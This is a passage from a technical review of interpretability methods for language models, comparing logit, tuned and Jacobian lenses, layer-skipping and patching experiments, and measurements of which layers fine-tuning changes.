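The model stays frozen during training. A_l starts as the identity matrix, and the software adjusts A_l and b_l on ordinary text to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output p_L and the readout q_l. Because the target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, this objective doesn't reward a lens for learning facts that the model lacks, as training on correct answers could.

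Training rewards a tuned lens for imitating the upper layers, which creates the opposite risk. Suppose a lower layer's hidden state identifies only the word "Abraham", and a later layer supplies "Lincoln". A linear map can learn this pairing from the training text, so the tuned lens would decode "Lincoln" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, tested the tuned lens on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The lens tended to skip that step and give the final output. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its matrix was effectively the identity, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_l. Since b_l is the same for every input, that advantage does not depend on the text the model is processing.

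Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's hidden states the directions that most influence the tuned lens's readout, and found that these directions tend to matter disproportionately for the model's own output too. The lens therefore seems to rely on features that the model uses, which is somewhat reassuring, but it may still combine them earlier than the model does.

The Claude study introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens, which isn't trained to match outputs. It measures how small changes to a hidden state at layer l alter the last layer's hidden states, at the same position and at later ones, and averages the effects over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J_l that replaces A_l, with no added vector. As Barez and colleagues point out, this readout characterises how a hidden state influences the model's outputs, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate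 the next token. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor substitute for a ground-truth probability. It also doesn't establish what the lower layers contain, because its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, it recovers intermediate steps that the logit lens largely misses, and in the last few layers all three lenses agree.

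### How far does the choice of lens move the rise?

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the actual next token first.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
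| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 |

Up to layer 9, accuracy is 5 to 8 points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. At layer 6, the tuned lens reaches about half of the final accuracy, compared with 28% for the logit lens. Accuracy passes half of its final value a little more than one layer earlier, but it still rises fastest in the same layers. With the tuned lens, it rises by about 5 points per layer from layer 7 to layer 9 and by about 1 point per layer from layer 1 to layer 4. The softmax does not distort accuracy by rank, so this is further evidence that real models make more progress in some layers than in others.

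GPT-2 is a favourable case, because the logit lens was developed on it and works reasonably well there. Chlenski and colleagues studied newer models, measuring whether pairs of them agree on how much each deleted sentence matters for the answer. Agreement was close to zero for the first 55% of the depth (an r² of at most 0.08), rose sharply up to about 70%, and ended near 0.40. To test whether this pattern depended on the logit lens, they trained tuned lenses on separate true-or-false questions and repeated part of the analysis on 100 held-out prompts. The change of lens made no significant difference. A tuned lens trained on the task itself ought to have a good chance of finding the answer early, so the late rise probably isn't just an artefact of the logit lens. But they call the check exploratory, since it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

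### Applying a lens to a fine-tuned model

A lens is trained for a particular model, so it may not fit that model after fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They compared a lens trained on Vicuna with one trained only on LLaMA, which they combined with Vicuna's unembedding. On chat data, they found no significant difference. On general web text, the LLaMA lens increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. A token usually spans several bytes, so the increase per token could be noticeable.

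More recent work is more cautious. *U-Space* (2026), which uses Jacobian lenses to study uncertainty, treats the averaged matrix as specific to one checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights). *Silent Dissent* (2026) tests whether models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. The public lens for Gemma, one of the models tested, was fitted on the base version, so the study fitted a new lens on the instruction-tuned version and kept the old one as a secondary check.

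A new lens trained on the fine-tuned model isn't necessarily better for locating task adaptation. Suppose that fine-tuning changes only the top layer and makes the model always answer "Yes" or "No". A tuned lens trained on this model can reproduce the change at layer 1 by setting b_1 to favour those two words. The probability of the correct word would then rise in the lower layers, even though fine-tuning had not changed them. Applying one lens to both models avoids this problem, because any difference between the readouts must come from the hidden states, provided that the unembedding and final normalisation are the same. However, a base-model lens may miss information that fine-tuning has moved into new directions. The result is more credible if both lenses give the same depth.

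The training method can matter as much as the lens. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to have a harmless quirk, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They used several training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The 16-layer models in the table below mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of relevant replies.

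Szablewski and colleagues then ran each model and its base model on general chat data, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and applied the logit lens to the difference. Their score is the average total probability of quirk-related tokens among the top 100. The layers are numbered from 0 to 15.

| Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |
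| Preference training on pairs of better and worse replies | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Quirk data added to the developers' own preference training | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.034 |

At layer 14, supervised fine-tuning leaves the weakest trace of the three methods, but at layer 15 it leaves by far the strongest. Someone using the logit lens to find the quirk would reach different conclusions about its depth in models that behave almost identically. The methods ranked differently for other quirks. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens to the fine-tuned submarine models without subtracting the base model, the scores at layer 15 were about 0.00001 or lower.

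These models have only about a billion parameters, and the experiment tracked a topic across mostly unrelated text rather than the answer to a question. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the task alone determines the depth at which an adaptation becomes readable.

### Which token should count as the answer?

Even with the lens settled, the curve depends on which tokens the experimenter counts, because one answer can be spelled many ways. Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of "true", which combine three capitalization patterns with three ways of starting the token. If a readout splits a probability of 0.9 evenly among three variants, a curve that follows only one of them will show 0.3. The most probable variant could also change from one layer to the next, which would make that curve rise or fall without any change in the answer.

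When an answer has more than one token, tracking only the first is convenient but can be ambiguous. In the Claude study, the idea of blackmail appeared in the Jacobian lens only as "black", and photosynthesis as "phot". For names, *Silent Dissent* takes the first token of each content word, leaving out generic words such as "University", and uses the best rank among them. It checks whether that rank is in the top 100 and subtracts the result for a control name. The control matters because some names might rank fairly high whatever the prompt.

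Scoring the whole answer removes the ambiguity but includes tokens that are easy to predict from the ones before them. The first token also tends to emerge at a deeper layer than later ones, so averaging over all tokens can place the rise at too shallow a layer. Plotting a separate curve for each token position avoids both problems.

The choice of token also determines whether a curve tracks content or format. In the story about Michael's family, the probability of the correct word is a product:

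p(daughter) = p(any family word) × p(daughter, given a family word)

Suppose a lower layer's readout gives all 14 family words together a probability of 0.01, and "daughter" has 80% of that. Its probability is 0.008, which looks like zero on a graph. Further up, the family words together reach 0.95 and the share of "daughter" is 85%, so its probability is 0.81. The upper layers have mostly made family words as a group more likely, and have barely changed the relative probabilities within the group. An ordinary ground-truth curve could look the same if the upper layers were instead working out the relationship. The difference is central to the claim that lower layers extract content and upper layers refine the answer.

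### Averages over examples

Answers emerge at different depths. Balogh recorded the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the correct token at the top. In GPT-2 Small, this happened at layer 0 for 6.2% of tokens, at each of layers 7, 8 and 9 for about 6%, and at layer 11 for 3.0%. For 53% of tokens, the correct token never ranked first. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" ranks first from layer 0. In a sentence about the 1969 landing, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10.

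Averaging can turn abrupt jumps into a gentle slope. If each answer's probability jumped from 0 to 1 at a single layer, and these layers were spread evenly from 16 to 28, the average would rise in a straight line. A steep rise in the average requires many answers' probabilities to rise at about the same depth.

The layer where the average probability starts to climb is especially sensitive to a few examples. With 100 examples, the average reaches 0.05 as soon as five answers have a probability near 1. A boundary placed there reflects the five earliest answers and gives little information about the other 95. It would be better to find the layer from which each answer remains the most probable and plot the distribution of these layers.

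### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable readout | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model output if the upper layers added nothing? | Logit lens | Ground-truth probability |
| When does the model start to favour the right answer over a specific wrong one? | Logit lens, repeated with a tuned lens | Log-odds for each example |
| When does the model settle on the expected kind of answer? | Logit lens, repeated with a tuned lens | Total probability of all answers of that kind |
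| How much of the final prediction is still missing? | Logit lens or tuned lens | KL divergence from the final output |
| At what depth does fine-tuning alter the readable answer? | The same lens on both models | Difference in log-odds between the models |

Log-odds require a competing answer, which is easier to identify in some tasks than in others. In Chen and colleagues' shop dialogues, the competitor is "No" when the right answer is "Yes". For a HotpotQA question about a singer's former band, it could be another band mentioned in the articles. Summaries and translations have no obvious single competitor. One option for them is to measure the correct token's lead over the strongest other token, although that token may change from layer to layer and put kinks in the curve.

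## Do language models gather information first and settle the answer later?

Chen and colleagues propose that the lower layers gather information and the upper layers shape the answer. A lens alone can't establish this. Researchers have tested it more directly by skipping layers, overwriting hidden states and moving hidden states from one prompt to another. The results support a rough division between gathering information and settling the answer. They also show that models have this division before fine-tuning, and that the upper layers do more than format the answer.

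In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) described stages in BERT, a Google model that predates today's chat models and reads text in both directions. They fine-tuned it to answer questions, then plotted its hidden states and trained probes on every layer. The lowest layers grouped words by topic, and the middle layers linked names to their attributes. Further up, the hidden states of the question moved close to those of the sentences that answer it, and the last layers separated the answer from the other words. Fine-tuning barely changed how well the probes recognised names and relations, except in the last layers of one model. On two of the three datasets, the probes were best at identifying the relevant sentences in the upper layers, whereas Chen and colleagues place this step in the lower layers.

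Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models that had no task fine-tuning. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer ruined their predictions. They proposed four stages: joining word pieces into words and names, building features, turning features into candidate tokens from about the halfway point, and sharpening the prediction. They warned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

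### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether the upper layers build on one another's results. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their measurements on just 10 GSM8K problems.

They began with the size of each layer's contribution. If Δ_l = h_l − h_(l−1) is everything that layer l adds to the residual stream, its relative contribution is

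r_l = ‖Δ_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖

This ratio was fairly steady through the lower half of the layers and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. A small contribution can also matter a lot if it lies along the direction that separates two possible answers.

Next, they compared the direction of each contribution with the direction of the existing hidden state, using the cosine similarity:

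c_l = (Δ_l · h_(l−1)) / (‖Δ_l‖ ‖h_(l−1)‖)

A positive cosine between the hidden state and the vector a layer adds to it suggests that the layer strengthens features already in the state, a negative cosine that it partly erases them, and a cosine near zero that it writes something new. For example, if the state has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 2 with a cosine of −0.5, the state shrinks from 10 to 9 along its original direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine started near zero, was positive for a while, and then stayed mostly negative until the middle of the model, where it abruptly turned positive at about the depth where the layers' contributions shrank. The measure is crude because a layer that strengthens an old feature while writing a new one appears only to strengthen.

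Neither measure tests whether anything depends on a layer's output. For that, Csordás and colleagues ran each text twice, and in the second run they skipped one layer, s, by passing its input straight to the next. They then calculated how much the contribution of each higher layer l had changed:

‖Δ_l − Δ'_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

where Δ'_l is the contribution in the second run. They kept the largest change across all positions and problems, so that even a rarely used connection would show up. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed the contributions of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the upper half had much less effect on the layers above it.

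Skipping an upper layer still changed the output probabilities for the current token about as much as skipping a lower layer did. Each upper layer seems to matter to the next prediction, but its contribution depends little on those of the other upper layers.

The contrast was greater for later tokens. In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect at the positions after it. Skipping layers in the upper half barely affected computation there, except for a few layers near the top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping lower layers did. This suggests that the upper half mostly works on the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results for later tokens to use.

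There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, a hidden state at one position can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer's output therefore can't affect later positions, and the outputs of the layers just below it can do so through only a few layers, so some decline with depth follows from the model's design. The sharp drop near the middle is more informative. Second, the experiment keeps the text fixed. When a model writes a solution itself, the upper layers help determine each word, and later words depend on it. If skipping an upper layer turned a 4 into a 5, the rest of the calculation would start from the wrong number.

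At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the logit lens's output and the final output begins to fall, and the lens's five top-ranked tokens start to match the final five. The skipping experiment doesn't use a lens, so its agreement with these results is good evidence that the probability curve reflects a real change in how the layers work.

Ten problems from one dataset are enough to show a large contrast between the two halves, but too few to tell at which layer the boundary falls. The contrast also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in two Qwen 3 models, but a third Qwen 3 model, the 32B, differs. Its lower layers appear to work independently of what they computed at earlier positions, and information from those positions comes together only from around layer 40.

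### When does the last position stop reading the others?

If a model has finished gathering information by its upper layers, interfering with the rest of the prompt there shouldn't affect its output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on four 32-layer models without a lens or further training. At a chosen layer, they interfered with the hidden states of all tokens before the current one, then let the model continue.

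They did this in two main ways. Freezing copies the earlier tokens' hidden states into all higher layers, so the current position can still attend to them but they no longer change. Noise replaces the hidden states with random vectors of the same length, which removes their content. The table gives the approximate layer from which interference barely affected the model's performance.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
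|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capital cities | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | 15 | 20–25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | Llemma-7B | 16 | 29 |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | Llama2-7B | 20 | 25–27 |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | Yi-6B | 25 | never |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | Mistral-7B | 30 | never |

The gap between the freezing and noise results suggests that models keep gathering information past the middle layer. When a model names a capital, the earlier tokens are ready by about layer 15, but the current position keeps taking information from them for several more layers. In the task here most like HotpotQA, finding an answer in a paragraph, noise lowered the score in two of three models even when it was added near the top layer. However, a drop after adding noise is weaker evidence than no drop, because random vectors may disrupt the model as well as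 remove information.

Arithmetic depends on attention in layers throughout the model. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz switched off attention from a given layer upwards, Llemma-7B's arithmetic performance fell to chance, whichever layer they started from. Some models could still do the other tasks when only the upper layers lost attention.

In their last experiment, they replaced the hidden states for "Italy" in a question about its capital with those for "France" from another prompt. When they did this in the lower layers, the model answered "Paris". When they did it in roughly the top third of the layers, the model still answered "Rome", because it had already copied the relevant information from the country's name to the last position. The two-phase account works well for a simple question like this.

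### Collecting the options before choosing one

After a model has mostly finished gathering information, it may still have to select one of several possible answers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses tuned lenses to follow this process in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Each prompt contained four worked examples and then a question with a fixed set of answers. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with the options A to D, and others asked whether a text was positive or negative.

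The valid options usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, but their order wasn't settled by then. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU kept changing through the upper layers, with some preference for A around the middle. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues checked this with activation patching, which doesn't require a lens. While a model was answering an MMLU question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a sentiment question at the same layer. When they did this in the lower layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but above a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the switch occurred at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The exception was Llama3-8B,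 where near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter ranked among the options. Llama3-8B is the closest of the four to Chen and colleagues' main model, so a lens could well misplace the transition in their model too.

The patching experiment shows that the kind of answer is settled at the answer position partway through the layers. It doesn't show that the choice between "positive" and "negative" comes later, because Gupta and colleagues recorded only which set of options the output belonged to. The evidence for a late choice comes from the tuned lens. It agrees with the true-or-false measurements of Chlenski and colleagues, but both methods read the hidden states through the unembedding.

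The same experiment could settle this. After the swap, the model can no longer attend to the text it was classifying, because every earlier position belongs to the exam question. If it still gave the correct sentiment after a swap just above the transition, the hidden state must already have contained the choice. If it did no better than chance there but improved with a swap higher up, the choice would depend on computation in the upper layers.

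### One answer, several depths

Gupta and colleagues also measured the depth at which factual answers emerge, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For each token, they recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked it at the top. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
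| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

The depth therefore ranges from layer 12 to layer 27 in one model, on one kind of question. A boundary based on the first four tokens of each answer, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, would shift with answer length even if the model retrieved all the facts in the same layers.

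The table covers only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a longer answer did not need more layers than a one-token answer. The extra depth for correct answers may therefore reflect which facts the models get right, not just how many tokens an answer has.

In ordinary text, words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking at about layer 5, while nouns and verbs reached it at about layer 20. Part of this difference may come from early guesses of common words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third in the final output. When the right word is "the", such a guess is correct before the model has used much of the context.

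### What counts as refinement?

Chen and colleagues say that the upper layers refine the answer. This could mean polishing an answer whose content is already fixed, but researchers use the word for several different processes:

- Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measures refinement as the number of layers between the one where the correct token first ranks at the top and the one where the correct prediction becomes final.
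- For Csordás and colleagues, it is the gradual movement of the readout towards the model's final output.
- For Gupta and colleagues, it includes replacing one word with another. About 80% of the common words that rank first at the lowest layer of Pythia-6.9B are no longer first at the end.

Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, changing the answer to an exam question from A to C counts as refinement, even though it changes the entire content of the answer. Kongmanee's definition is narrower, but it also covers more than format. In a test with several documents, refinement took more layers when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or end. A document's position doesn't affect how the answer should be formatted, so the extra layers were probably doing something else.

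One HotpotQA question asks about Andrew Wood's former band. Both "Malfunkshun" and "Mother Love Bone" appear in the articles, and the lower layers might make both names likely. If the upper layers then make the right one more likely than the other, they also help answer the question.

This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' main result. The base model's upper layers still run without LoRA, and they may already be good at choosing between candidates. If so, the scores would hold up because the choice needed little new training, not because the upper layers only handle formatting.

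Deleting whole layers is a harsher test. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) divides a model into a "silent" phase, before the decision emerges, and a "decisive" phase after it. A greedy procedure for pruning Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B first deleted layers from the decisive phase without a collapse in performance. Performance collapsed once the procedure began to delete layers from the silent phase. The models can evidently reach a decision without some of their upper layers. This doesn't prove that a lower layer matters more than an upper one, because the procedure deleted lower layers only after it had removed many upper ones.

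### Base models already have the transition

A transition that appears only after fine-tuning would be a good candidate for the place where a model adapts to its task. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) provides a way to check, because it compares base Qwen2.5 models with two kinds of fine-tuned versions of the same models. The developers trained the "instruct" versions to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the others on long, written-out reasoning from its R1 model.

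They located the transition in three ways: where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the readout's top five tokens and the final output's top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results on GSM8K as percentages of depth.

| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
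|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, base | 65 | 85 | 96 |
| 14B, instruct | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| 14B, long reasoning | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| 32B, base | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| 32B, instruct | 73 | 92 | 95 |
| 32B, long reasoning | 67 | 88 | 92 |

Neither kind of training moves the transition far. Across these two model sizes and the three measures and three datasets that Hu, Zhou and Zhang used, the transition differs between a base model and its further-trained versions by at most 4 layers, out of 48 or 64. Training on long reasoning makes the models much better at hard problems without moving the transition to higher layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang suggest that these models improve by writing more steps, not by computing more within each one.

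The comparison is less clean for the 1.5B and 7B models, because the base versions in the study had been specially trained in mathematics, while the instruct versions came from the general models. The measures are also unstable. In the 1.5B reasoning model, the transition measured by KL divergence comes at 7% of the depth on GSM8K, but at 75% and 89% on the other two datasets.

The transition layer also differs between columns. In the 14B base model, the cosine turns positive 10 layers before the KL divergence halves, and the top-five overlap doesn't reach 0.3 for another 5 layers. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since the halfway point of a decline always comes after its start. Still, anyone using the transition as a boundary for removing LoRA would get quite different boundaries from the three measures.

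Csordás and colleagues' results for Llama support the same conclusion. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping any layer affected later predictions somewhat more than in the base model, but the contrast between the lower and upper halves remained. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. At first, the upper layers seemed to have become more important for later tokens, but when they looked at individual problems, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

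The unequal roles of the layers seem to develop in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much layers compute only in combination. For two layers i and j, with i below j, this is the difference that layer i makes to what layer j adds:

U = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

Here g_i and g_j stand for what the two layers add to a hidden state h. If U is zero, layer j would have added the same vector without layer i. For larger groups, Kim and Lim also subtract everything that smaller groups can explain.

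In Pythia-410M, this joint part grew from 0.35 times the size of the upper layer's contribution at the start of pretraining to 0.62 times at the end, for pairs of neighbouring layers. For groups of six layers, the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.98, and the joint part became concentrated in a band of lower layers, though not the very lowest. The joint part grew in all seven models tested. Removing it damaged predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size, so the predictions depend on it. These results fit the skipping experiment, in which lower layers built on one another much more than upper layers did.

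*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports a similar development in a model trained on artificial data. Early in training, only the initial layers were active, and they used the statistics of two or three neighbouring tokens. Later, the upper half of the layers began to refine the prediction step by step.

The depth of the transition also seems to depend little on the task. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found similar values for everyday language, grade-school mathematics and competition problems. Csordás and colleagues found no tendency for harder mathematics or questions with more steps to use more layers. Curth and colleagues partly disagree. In their family stories, a longer chain of relationships generally led the models to start moving information between tokens in lower layers, and some larger models needed fewer layers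 to reach plausible answers for easy stories. Their design is better suited to finding such differences because it controls the number of steps and requires only one answer token, whereas the other two studies average over many tokens.

A transition near the middle of the base model could explain why Chen and colleagues' best boundary was at about layer 15 to 20 of 32 on all four tasks. Above that depth, the base model may already do what the tasks require. If so, the boundary would reflect a change in how the base model processes text and wouldn't show which layers had learned to translate or solve arithmetic problems.

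Curth and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories and compared them with the originals. They trained some with LoRA in the attention parts only and others by updating all the weights. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths seen in training. With LoRA, the family words became readable at about the same depth as in the base model, so what had changed could not be inferred from the depth of the rise. With full fine-tuning, they became readable much earlier, especially in the larger models, which also lost their general language ability.

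Activation patching did reveal a change in the LoRA models. They still moved information between tokens in roughly the same range of layers, but the story's first relationship reached the final position in considerably later layers.

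## Which layers does fine-tuning change, and which need to be trained?

Fine-tuning can change a model without changing the depth at which answers become readable, so researchers also compare the model's weights or hidden states before and after fine-tuning. To find out which layers are worth training, they train some and freeze the rest. Weights and hidden states usually change most near the output, but the best layers to train are often different ones.

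### Weight change, hidden-state change and task score

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the weight change of layer l as

ΔW_l = √( Σ ‖W_tuned − W_base‖² )

The sum is over the layer's four attention matrices, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The measure leaves out the feed-forward part, which holds more of the weights than attention does in most models.

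For hidden states, one runs the same texts through both models and compares the results layer by layer. One measure is the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the texts are arranged relative to one another. Let K_base be a table of the similarities between all pairs of texts in the base model, after centring, and K_tuned the same table for the fine-tuned model. Then

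CKA = ⟨K_base, K_tuned⟩ / (‖K_base‖ · ‖K_tuned‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is the same, even if fine-tuning has rotated all the hidden states together.

The third measurement is a task score. The experimenter trains LoRA matrices in a few layers and compares the model's score with that of a model trained in every layer.

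Measuring weight change and measuring hidden-state change can give different answers about which layers fine-tuning affects. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 8 in a 32-layer model. The hidden states will differ from layer 8 upwards, because each later state contains what layer 8 added and the later layers respond to it. The hidden-state change can therefore keep growing through layers whose weights are identical in the original and fine-tuned models. Neither measurement shows whether training layer 20 instead would have taught the model the same task.

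### The largest changes and the best scores

Zhao and colleagues compared base models with versions that their developers had fine-tuned on instructions. They used Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, the similarity between the two versions' hidden states, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to 0.94. Fine-tuning moved the average hidden state by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end. Hidden states also get larger towards the output, so absolute distance exaggerates the difference between layers.

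Zhao and colleagues then read next-token predictions directly from each layer. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, rose above 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14, and fell to 0.52 at the final layer. They link this rise to task adaptation, but base models also have a late rise.

To measure weight changes, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves on a separate dataset. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the lower layers, rose from the midpoint onwards, and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. Fine-tuning therefore changed the lower layers too, by about half as much as the last one.

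The size of a layer's change seems to be a poor guide to how much the layer matters. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo2 model into five equal blocks of layers and trained LoRA in one or more of them on GSM8K. In OLMo2-1B, training only the top fifth, where the changes are largest, gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for LoRA in all layers. In OLMo2-7B, training a single fifth gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. They call this fifth "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second from the input, between 20% and 40% of the depth.

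The larger models also did best with LoRA on the middle layers. OLMo2-13B reached 30% with LoRA on the middle three fifths of its layers, 27% with all layers and 22% with only the bottom fifth. OLMo2-32B reached 32% with the second and third fifths, 29% with all layers and 25% with the bottom fifth.

These scores are good evidence against training just the layers whose weights change most, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. If all 1,319 test problems were used, the standard error of each score would be about 1.3 points. The 7B model's gain is far larger than that, but the 3-point gains in the two larger models are less certain, especially as each comes from the best of several settings. Something other than arithmetic ability may also have limited the scores, since the 32B model's best result is lower than the 7B model's. Because Zhao and colleagues kept the number of trained parameters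 nearly constant, the adapter for a single fifth of the layers presumably had LoRA matrices of higher rank than the full adapter did.

They repeated the comparison with ten blocks in OLMo2-13B on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Accuracy was 45.0% for the lowest block, peaked at 47.7% for the fifth, and fell to 38.2% for the highest. If the task was to tell hateful statements from harmless ones, guessing would have scored higher than any block, so these results are weak support for the middle layers.

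Training the middle layers raised the model's perplexity least. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 13.58 before fine-tuning. It rose to 13.60 with LoRA in the third and fourth fifths of the layers, 13.63 with the bottom fifth, 13.72 with the top fifth, and 13.76 with all layers. The middle setting trained twice as many layers as either single fifth, so the number of layers doesn't explain its small effect. But even the largest increase is only about 1%.

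Zhao and colleagues also built hybrid models by swapping blocks between the base and fine-tuned versions. In OLMo2-13B, the swaps changed MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to rank the layers.

### Why do the upper layers change more?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this kind of explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

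Billa compared hidden states from before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, using a rotation to align them as closely as possible and measuring the distance that remained. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, a line fitted to the seven distances sloped upwards, so the change tended to grow towards the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium.

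The next step was to remove the difference in update size. After every training step, the software rescaled each layer's update so that

‖ΔW_l‖ / ‖W_l‖ = 0.001

In training on next-token prediction, the slope rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.21 to 0.30 in OPT-125M, although it should have vanished if larger updates were the whole explanation. It fell from 0.13 to zero in Pythia-160M, whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel rather than in sequence as in the other two models. In models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both designs kept an upward slope.

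Larger updates therefore explain the pattern in only some models. Changes that accumulate from lower layers may explain much of the rest, so a rising curve of hidden-state change is weak evidence that most learning happens in the upper layers.

### One direction or many

Two layers can change by the same amount in different ways. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined the structure of the change in Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of a fresh copy of the model on each of four tasks, then subtracted the original hidden state for each token from the fine-tuned one. Chopra used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences varied most. The table gives the share of the variation along the strongest direction.

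| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Calling software tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |

At layer 7, tokens differ mainly in how far fine-tuning moves them along a single direction, while at layer 22 the movement spreads over many directions. Chopra interprets this as a broad shift in the lower layers, then more detailed changes higher up. The pattern is consistent across tasks, but it could have other causes. A few tokens with unusually large hidden states could dominate the result at layer 7, and by layer 22 the effects of many altered layers have mixed together.

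Cosine similarity can make a change look smaller than it is. In the same experiment, it stayed at or above 0.96 for every task and layer, but when two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28 times as long as either one.

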